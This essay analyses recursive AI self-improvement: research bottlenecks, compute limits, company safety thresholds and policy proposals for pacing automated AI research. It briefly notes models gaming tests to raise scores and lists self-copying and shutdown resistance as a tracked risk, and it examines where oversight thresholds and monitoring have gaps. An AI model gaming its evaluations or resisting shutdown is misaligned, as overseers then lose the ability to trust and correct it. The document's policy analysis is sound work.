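In the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough AI labour can make up for almost any shortage of people. But if a person has to approve each training run, adding a million automated programmers does not speed up the approval. Suppose that every task is like this, so that extra work on one cannot replace work on another. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people spend all their time on the rest, research effort can reach at most 1/(1 − *a*) times what the people could manage alone. As in Amdahl's law, the limit is 10 times when *a* is 0.9 and 100 times when *a* is 0.99, and only complete automation removes it.

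The cap also stops the feedback, so progress speeds up and then slows down, however capable the laboratory's AI is. Once effort reaches the cap, better software no longer increases effort, while further improvements keep getting harder to find. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, ten times as much research labour makes progress about twice as fast, but after four more doublings of the software, progress is back to its earlier pace.

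Economists described this kind of limit well before AI could write much code. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, perhaps including many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Similarly, in a laboratory, writing code would take almost no effort, and choosing and checking would take up a growing share of the work. People who expect an explosion have also used the paper, because it derives conditions under which automation could make growth explosive. Charles Jones, who co-wrote it, still thinks that automating intelligence may speed up economic growth, but in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) he expects "weak links" to slow the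 acceleration. He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

The cap is fixed only while a is fixed. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every six months, the cap would double every six months, and people would always do some of the work. This is close to Drexler's picture of automation that approaches completeness without reaching it. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which automation bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so it is unclear whether the real pace would be fast enough.

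Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose between the two extreme cases. They ask how strongly research responds to better AI at a given moment, with the number of people and the amount of compute held fixed. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities and asks whether the result exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is like r but counts compute as an input alongside labour. They take it to be about 1.
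- The response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms, which is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- The response of research effort to more capable AI, which is the unknown.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, research productivity has to rise by at least 15 per cent for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. A rough estimate puts the increase at 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived, and rising. The estimate rests largely on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter. People can still be working in the laboratory when the figure passes 15 per cent, so by this measure acceleration doesn't require complete human exit. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, because it may still run into diminishing returns.

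An acceleration that starts while people are still involved may not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that uses computing power for two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each process uses half the computing power, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

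### Does AI 2027 ignore Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, led to a long argument about these limits. In its median forecast, superintelligence in every cognitive field arrives about 13 months after the first "superhuman coder". Critics objected that the forecast ignored Amdahl's law. In one version of this objection, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

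The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't apply to the later stages of the scenario. These involve a "superhuman AI researcher", which by definition can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies. If it does the ten difficult activities no better than people but 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. So the critics are disputing how long it would take to build such a system. Making better models may require many skills besides machine-learning research, and the system would need all of them.

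Amdahl's law does apply to the earlier stage. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a superhuman coder as a system that a company could run as 30 agents per research engineer on 5 per cent of its compute, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition includes running experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so people could still be directing all of the research at this stage.

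Lifland and Jurkovic did allow for bottlenecks at this stage, so the charge that their reasoning ignored Amdahl's law was wrong. In one of their examples, AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 per cent, but algorithms improve only 15 per cent faster because compute is limited. Davidson and Houlden's middle values would give a similar figure, 13 per cent. But Lifland and Jurkovic's code contained an error, which they disclosed in December 2025. In their example of the error, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The published forecast therefore overstated how much partial automation would help, and the error moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

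Defenders of fast forecasts also reply that people will move to whatever work remains. Engineers who no longer write code can review it, and review was the bottleneck Anthropic reported. Moving people helps as long as they are good at the new job, and Jones's figure of 225 shows how much it could help if they were.

A stronger reply is that better judgement makes some of the work unnecessary. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but if a researcher can tell in advance that an experiment will fail, nobody has to write it, run it or read the result. Davidson and Houlden report that the *AI 2027* analysis includes gains from smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute. They report that it estimates a software progress speed-up of 5 times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for the superhuman researcher. Most of that difference has to come from judgement, not typing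 speed. The reply is therefore convincing for complete automation but much less so for partial automation, where people may still supply the research taste.

### Compute as the tighter limit

Replacing every researcher removes the human limit on research, but experiments still have to run on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) starts from the point when AI can perfectly replace human researchers. Whether chips then limit research depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research however many automated researchers there are, just as a fixed number of people did before. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of chips.

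Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. By their formula, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, or together about 15 times as fast. Extra copies help less than extra speed because they duplicate each other's work. Even with no people left in the research, progress therefore speeds up far less than labour grows, and a lower elasticity would reduce the speedup further.

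The evidence on the true value is thin. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that limited compute would prevent an explosion driven by software alone if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure the substitution inconclusive.

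Two other figures give conflicting evidence about how much progress depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, which suggests that experiments are expensive and that the company thought them worth the money. But when the *AI 2027* group asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, they said progress would be about 40 per cent slower, a surprisingly small loss if they are right. They were guessing about conditions they had not worked under, and the question was about a tenfold cut in compute, not a 900-fold rise in labour.

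Training also takes time, and a single large run can last three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which a laboratory uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making its AI more capable. This barely changed their results, though they assumed that training can keep getting shorter as research speeds up.

If compute is the tighter limit, removing the last people might not speed up research at all. Suppose the experiments in Larkfield's 100-day project take 20 days on its chips, and the three people can do their 10 days of work while the experiments run. The project then takes 20 days with or without the people. Buying more chips would shorten it, but those chips have to be manufactured.

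## 2023 to 2026: company safety rules and policy proposals set thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written safety rules that call for stronger precautions once AI takes over enough of their research. These rules required them to define RSI, or something close to it, as a test their staff could apply. The tests are more exact than most public statements about RSI, and people don't have to leave the work as fully to meet them. A company could cross every threshold while all its researchers were still working.

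### OpenAI: full automation or five times the speed

OpenAI first published its rules in December 2023. The latest version is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what the researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. All the researchers are still involved at this level, so High is a demanding version of the feedback definition. A model reaches "Critical" when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

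OpenAI gives two tests for "fully automated AI R&D", one of ability and one of speed, and passing either is enough. Neither test requires people to be gone, although the phrase itself expresses the no-human-research definition. A model passes the ability test if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It passes the speed test if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and the pace lasts for several months.

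Amdahl's law gives the share of work that people could still do under the speed test. If AI did its part instantly, research could go five times as fast with people still doing a fifth of the original work. If AI were only ten times as fast as people, they could still do a ninth of it. Larkfield's three people, who do a tenth, could therefore stay and the company could still pass a test for "fully automated" research. A company with no human researchers could fail the speed test if its experiments had to wait for chips. Its AI would count as Critical only if OpenAI judged it to be a superhuman scientist.

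OpenAI calls the ability test a leading indicator and the speed test a lagging one. It needs an earlier warning than the speed test gives. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, so three months of sustained progress would produce about three new generations before anyone could be sure that the model had met the speed test.

The earlier warning is also the vaguer one. A forum post from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI does not explain how a superhuman research scientist differs from models that already beat people at narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5, although outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. This gap is serious because OpenAI would be judging for itself whether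 it had to stop. Outsiders can get at least some evidence about speed from release dates, but whether an agent is a superhuman scientist is largely a matter of judgement.

The 2023 version put self-improvement under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to act for long periods without direction and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The 2025 version made self-improvement its own category and moved the other two to a list for further research. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. Separating the categories was sensible because a model can speed up research enormously while staying under human control, and being able to copy itself to another server doesn't make it a good researcher.

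### Anthropic: replace the researchers or double the pace

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. There are two ways to meet the threshold.

One is substitution, which requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is the no-human-research definition, stated as an ability, so Anthropic would meet it even if it still employed every researcher.

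The other is "dramatic acceleration", a version of the speed definition. AI capabilities overall must improve at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This condition makes it a test for a loop, because a single jump from better tools would not pass.

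Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling each year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, a year brings two normal years of progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

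How much automation this takes depends on λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. With Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.3, research effort must rise about 39-fold for algorithms to improve three times as fast. If every task is indispensable, that requires AI to do more than 97 per cent of the work. With the average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used, effort must rise only 2.2-fold, which AI could achieve by doing about 54 per cent of the work. Anthropic's speed threshold might therefore be close to either the majority definition or the no-human-research definition, and the evidence on λ is too poor to show which.

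The policy lets Anthropic act on what it can "observe or expect", and in November 2026 it declared the threshold met based on expected future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over, so a safety decision based on them comes too late. However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's decision without seeing the forecasts, some of which the company has kept confidential.

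Anthropic's public definition of RSI, which Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) repeated in October, is stricter than the company's safety threshold because it requires full autonomy. Anthropic can therefore cross the threshold even if no system meets its definition of RSI.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from employees and models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It promises to delay development until it has a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

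Earlier, stricter versions of the policy required Anthropic to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026, arguing that if one company pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument may be right about the industry as a whole, but without the requirement, reaching a threshold for RSI now leads mainly to more monitoring and reporting.

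The threshold has also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. The entry-level threshold described a partial exit, in which junior researchers become unnecessary but senior ones do not. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it published the rewritten policy. The current text has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic accepts that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible.

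The rewritten policy did not make clear whether AI had to double the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic also confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. With a λ of 0.3, doubling every researcher's productivity would make algorithms improve only about 23 per cent faster.

### Google DeepMind: separate levels for speed and automation

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for speed and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level once it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level fits the speed definition, except that DeepMind doesn't specify how many times faster progress must be. The automation level is close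 to the no-human-research definition.

DeepMind recommends stronger security for the automation level than for the acceleration level. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach these levels. Having separate levels lets a company respond to fast progress without deciding whether its researchers have become unnecessary. But the word "substantially" in the definition of the acceleration level leaves DeepMind free to decide how much faster progress must be to reach it.

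### Acceleration before full automation

A threshold at full automation can miss a large acceleration that happens earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in a May review that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely, which could contribute to the same danger.

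METR's objection is convincing on the companies' own terms, because the dangers they describe come from the pace of development. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could appear too fast for its current oversight to catch the risks, and Anthropic worries that other threats could develop very quickly. If models improve five times as fast as safeguards do, it matters little whether a laboratory has three researchers or none, unless the three notice problems in time and are willing to stop the work.

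METR also found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in the key fields. That evidence suggests the model could not replace researchers, but it shows much less about how much the model was already speeding up their work.

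METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared an updated review to match, so Anthropic seems to have accepted at least some of the criticism. However, Anthropic's policy already had a speed test in February, so the gap was in the report's argument, not in the rule.

The weakness of a speed threshold is that somebody has to measure the speed and find its cause. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that no company systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI-generated ideas. Until companies publish these figures, outsiders can check neither kind of threshold. Full automation would at least be easier to recognise, since a visitor could see whether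 anyone was still doing research.

### Rules about human approval and types of work

Other proposals set conditions on what people must still do, rather than on speed. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement, so the rule also covers an AI that trains its successor.

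The rule requires both approval and assistance, so the power to veto every project is not enough. Suppose Larkfield's three people only read a summary every Friday and stop what they dislike. Larkfield has crossed the line, because they have not explicitly approved anything or given any assistance. However, the rule does not define assistance. A company could argue that technicians who replace chips are assisting. If that counted, the company could remove every researcher and still comply until robots replaced the technicians.

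Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, would base the threshold on whether people control AI development. In *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), he argues that they must do so "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to enforce this worldwide. He treats "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input to its own production, as a separate matter. He writes that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice, and he fears that alarm about RSI will lead governments to treat the practice itself as dangerous.

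Ball is right that the feedback definition would not work as a legal threshold, because every AI company met it years ago. But his own threshold does not address METR's concern. Three people could have real power to stop Larkfield and still have no time to understand what they were approving. They would gradually lose control as development sped up, even if the rules stayed the same. A law based on actual control would need to specify how much time and information those people must have.

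The Institute for Security and Technology, a security nonprofit, tries to develop more practical criteria in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It defines RSI as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This definition sets no condition on human involvement and requires only that the output of one round do the work in the next. Karpathy's agent, for example, improved a small chatbot, but the chatbot did not improve anything itself, so that experiment would count as ordinary development.

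The institute expects RSI to arrive gradually and reports no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The focus on configurations is useful because the same model could be a coding assistant in one company and run the whole training process in another, and a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

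A different approach is to restrict the work a new model may do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he distinguishes AI that assists in development from full RSI, in which an AI builds its successor with no human participation. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period.

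Amodei wants to prevent RSI under the no-human-research definition, but the waiting period would also restrict partial automation, because researchers could not use the new model during the wait even as an assistant on capability work. If a company needed no time to build each model, a 60-day wait would limit it to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year.

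A waiting period does not limit how large each step is, and older models could presumably keep working in the meantime. The exception for safety work could also be hard to police. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model a better researcher.

In a 2026 open letter, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies asked the government to support tools for pacing "automated AI development". The phrase is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean any automation or only complete automation. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take it to mean slowing progress towards full automation. On that reading, any useful rule has to take effect while people are still doing some of the research.

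### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

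Their preferred yardstick, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

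This proposal uses none of the five definitions, because it limits what a model can do regardless of whether people or machines built it. A fully automated laboratory could work up to the same limit as one staffed entirely by people, and both would have to stop there.

The limit would catch an intelligence explosion whatever its cause, including one that came mostly from more chips. But an automated laboratory could reach the limit within weeks, before anyone had prepared the safeguards. Perplexity alone also cannot show how far a model exceeds people, because people don't normally predict text one token at a time and so there is no obvious human value to compare with. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity eight days earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes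 that the plan did not settle which safety milestone would allow companies to proceed, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Altman and Brockman propose that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor the models. A company could therefore automate all its research and still need people who understand what its AI is doing.

The rules give different results for two versions of Larkfield. In one, the three researchers stay and AI makes progress six times as fast as in 2024. In the other, AI has replaced all the researchers at similar cost, but chips are so scarce that progress is no faster than before.

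| Rule | Three researchers, six times the speed | No researchers, no faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Reached, if the pace lasts several months | Reached only if the AI counts as a superhuman scientist |
| Anthropic's threshold | Reached, if automation is a main cause and more acceleration looks likely | Reached |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Acceleration level reached | Automation level reached |
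| Beijing red line | Respected, if the three explicitly approve and assist | Crossed, unless managers and technicians count |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Depends on the model's capability | Depends on the model's capability |

### What laws and bills cover

Legislators have so far concentrated on transparency and particular kinds of harm. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly than SB 53 defines it, so the company handles the SB 53 definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework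 has no separate tier for self-improvement, although OpenAI's voluntary rules have a category for it.

Two sets of documents make it harder to know which threshold applies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and another "for real". If he is right, Anthropic may be able to choose how far to follow its threshold for automated research.

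In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require qualified outsiders to test frontier models in four areas of risk, including automated research that could accelerate the other risks. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These figures determine which companies the law would cover, not how much of the research AI must do before it counts as automated.

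Federal politicians have mostly argued about superintelligence instead. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "too powerful for humans to control". Like Altman and Brockman's limits, such a ban would depend on what an AI can do, regardless of whether people or machines built it.

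## 2025 and 2026: research automated, physical labour still human

Suppose Larkfield's three researchers have resigned, so the company now meets the no-human-research definition. Technicians still replace failed chips, builders still put up data centres, and other companies' workers run the factories that make the chips. How much Larkfield's AI can now improve depends on how far software improvements can take it before it needs more or better hardware.

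### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could improve AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A company can double its effective compute by doubling its number of chips or by getting the same results from half the computation.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else about a model that doesn't depend on new chips. It replaces the technical staff of companies such as OpenAI, while chip designers, factory workers and technicians keep working as before. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new frontier model. Improvements made after the main training run take much less time.

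In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). People still build and run the factories. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but installing new technology takes months, and printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so no human workers are needed. New chip factories currently take years to build.

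| Loop | People whose work AI or robots take over | Delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers and engineers | About 3 months | 50% | 12 or 13 |
| Chip technology | Chip researchers and designers | Many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Miners, builders and factory workers | Years | 80% | 5 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 orders of magnitude is a factor of a trillion. Davidson and colleagues give 13 orders of magnitude for software in their summary but 12 in their detailed estimates. The probabilities are for each loop separately and don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

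The 50 per cent figure for software depends on the same uncertain estimates of r as before. History looks more encouraging for chip technology. Each doubling of all the resources that go into hardware research has come with about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys, although extra thinking alone would achieve less. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. But this loop is also the furthest from existing, because it requires robots that can do every job in the supply chain.

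The figures for room to grow are much rougher than they look. To get 12 orders of magnitude for software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would give five orders of magnitude, and they add about seven more for learning more efficiently than a brain does. For chips, only about two of the six orders of magnitude come from the current kind of technology, and the rest would require hardware close to a physical limit on energy efficiency. The five orders of magnitude for production assume that all the energy comes from Earth, and capturing the sun's entire output would add nine more.

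### Explosions that leave physical work to people

The loops can produce three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the AI-technology explosion and about 90 per cent for the full-stack explosion.

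Neither a software explosion nor an AI-technology explosion requires robots. Davidson and colleagues write that "physical automation isn't required" for the AI-technology kind. People could make every chip and lay every cable while effective compute rose by up to 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude that all three loops could provide. Under the no-human-labour definition, none of this would be RSI.

Whether that is a serious fault depends on which scenario happens. In Davidson and colleagues' "rapid" scenario, software alone improves at least a millionfold over months, and the resulting technology then shortens the delays in making chips. Somebody using the no-human-labour definition would announce RSI after most of the change had happened. In their "bumpy" scenario, the software explosion fades after about a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for hardware. In their "gradual"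 scenario, improvements in software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress. It starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only as robots take over production, so the no-human-labour definition would pick out the right event.

### Does self-improvement require better hardware?

Bentley would not accept a software explosion as RSI, because he requires a system to improve its own hardware and test itself in the real world. He told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense".

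The hardware condition seems too strict. Suppose Larkfield's AI finds a training method that needs half as much computation. The company uses it to train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model finds the next method sooner. AI is then improving AI in a repeated loop, although the chips haven't changed. Bentley's condition works better as a claim about how far the loop can go, because software gains must run out eventually, though not necessarily soon. Even if only three of Davidson and colleagues' 12 orders of magnitude are achievable, that is a thousandfold gain, which they equate with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

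The condition also doesn't require people to stop working in factories. An AI that designed better chips would be improving its hardware in any ordinary sense, even if people manufactured the chips.

His demand for real-world testing is harder to answer. A computer can check code and many proofs by itself, but not whether a robot can thread a cable through a crowded rack. An AI that chose its improvements by computer tests alone might mostly get better at the tests. Live Science notes that models can already raise their scores by exploiting flaws in how people test them. Still, Larkfield could get real-world evidence without researchers, because its customers would try each new model on their own work and complain when it failed. And an AI that improved only at tasks a computer can check could still become much better at large parts of AI research.

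The practical evidence Live Science describes for a software-only loop is modest. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds improving a language model with 30 billion parameters, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's test scores rose a little. But the model was apparently separate from the system improving it, so its gains did not make the next round of research any better.

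### If Larkfield's technicians leave

Suppose Larkfield has 4,000 servers with eight AI chips in each, and buys no more. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job that used about as many chips. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, so Larkfield can expect about nine a day. Hardware caused 78 per cent of Meta's interruptions.

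If the technicians walked out, the AI would still be doing research the next day. Nobody could install equipment or replace broken parts, but most interruptions don't immediately require either. For example, Meta's software finds a faulty server, removes it from the job and restarts training with a spare.

Some failures don't put a server out of use. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures. A study of a smaller system with 256 chips found that restarting fixed 73 per cent. Many of the remaining failures need a reset rather than a repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures over 55 days in a cluster of 63 servers. Ten of the failures had error codes for which the standard remedy is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server, all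 of which software can usually do.

The broken parts accumulate, however. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, or just under 5 per cent. If Larkfield keeps the same proportion and every failure at IBM's rates is permanent, its spares will last between one month and two and a half. After that, the AI has to train on fewer servers each month:

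share of servers left = (1 − d)^t

Here d is the share that fails for good each month, and t is the number of months. The table also includes a loss of 1 per cent, because software could fix some of the failures that IBM counted.

| Lost each month | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Yearly software gain that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% | 30% | 13% |
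| 2% | 78% | 48% | 9% | 27% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 0.2% | 85% |

The last column shows that Larkfield's AI could keep improving for a while with nobody in the building. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, Larkfield's effective compute would still rise by about 60 per cent in the first year if it lost 5 per cent of its servers every month. The pace would probably fall as the chips failed, since fewer chips means fewer experiments, but automated research could be faster than the human research behind the estimate.

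A constant rate of loss is a simplification. The same few machines often fail repeatedly, so removing them helps more than it would if all machines failed equally often. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. But older hardware may fail more often, and a burst pipe or power supply fault could stop thousands of servers at once. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job, but people were looking after the cooling at the time.

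If the technicians stay, Larkfield keeps nearly all its chips, and everything in the software loop can still improve. The AI can find better training methods, make better data and get more useful work from the same machines. Human engineers at Meta have already made a large gain in the last of these. On about 100,000 chips, some part fails every 18 minutes, and each recovery used to stop the whole job for 10 minutes, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues let the healthy groups of chips continue while the broken group recovers, and they report that this raises the figure to 80 per cent, or 1.8 times as much useful training from the same number of chips.

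### Needing people and waiting for people

Larkfield can't do without its technicians in the long run, but they have little effect on its speed. Meta's training run on 32,000 chips spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. Even if technicians had prevented every failure, the run would have been only 3 to 5 per cent faster, and doubling the number of technicians would have helped less than that.

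People can also slow a process that doesn't need them. If the three researchers had stayed only to approve training runs, and had taken a week over each one, the AI would have waited a week each time. The number of people who remain is therefore a poor guide to how fast the process runs, because three people who approve everything can slow a company down more than 300 who do repairs.

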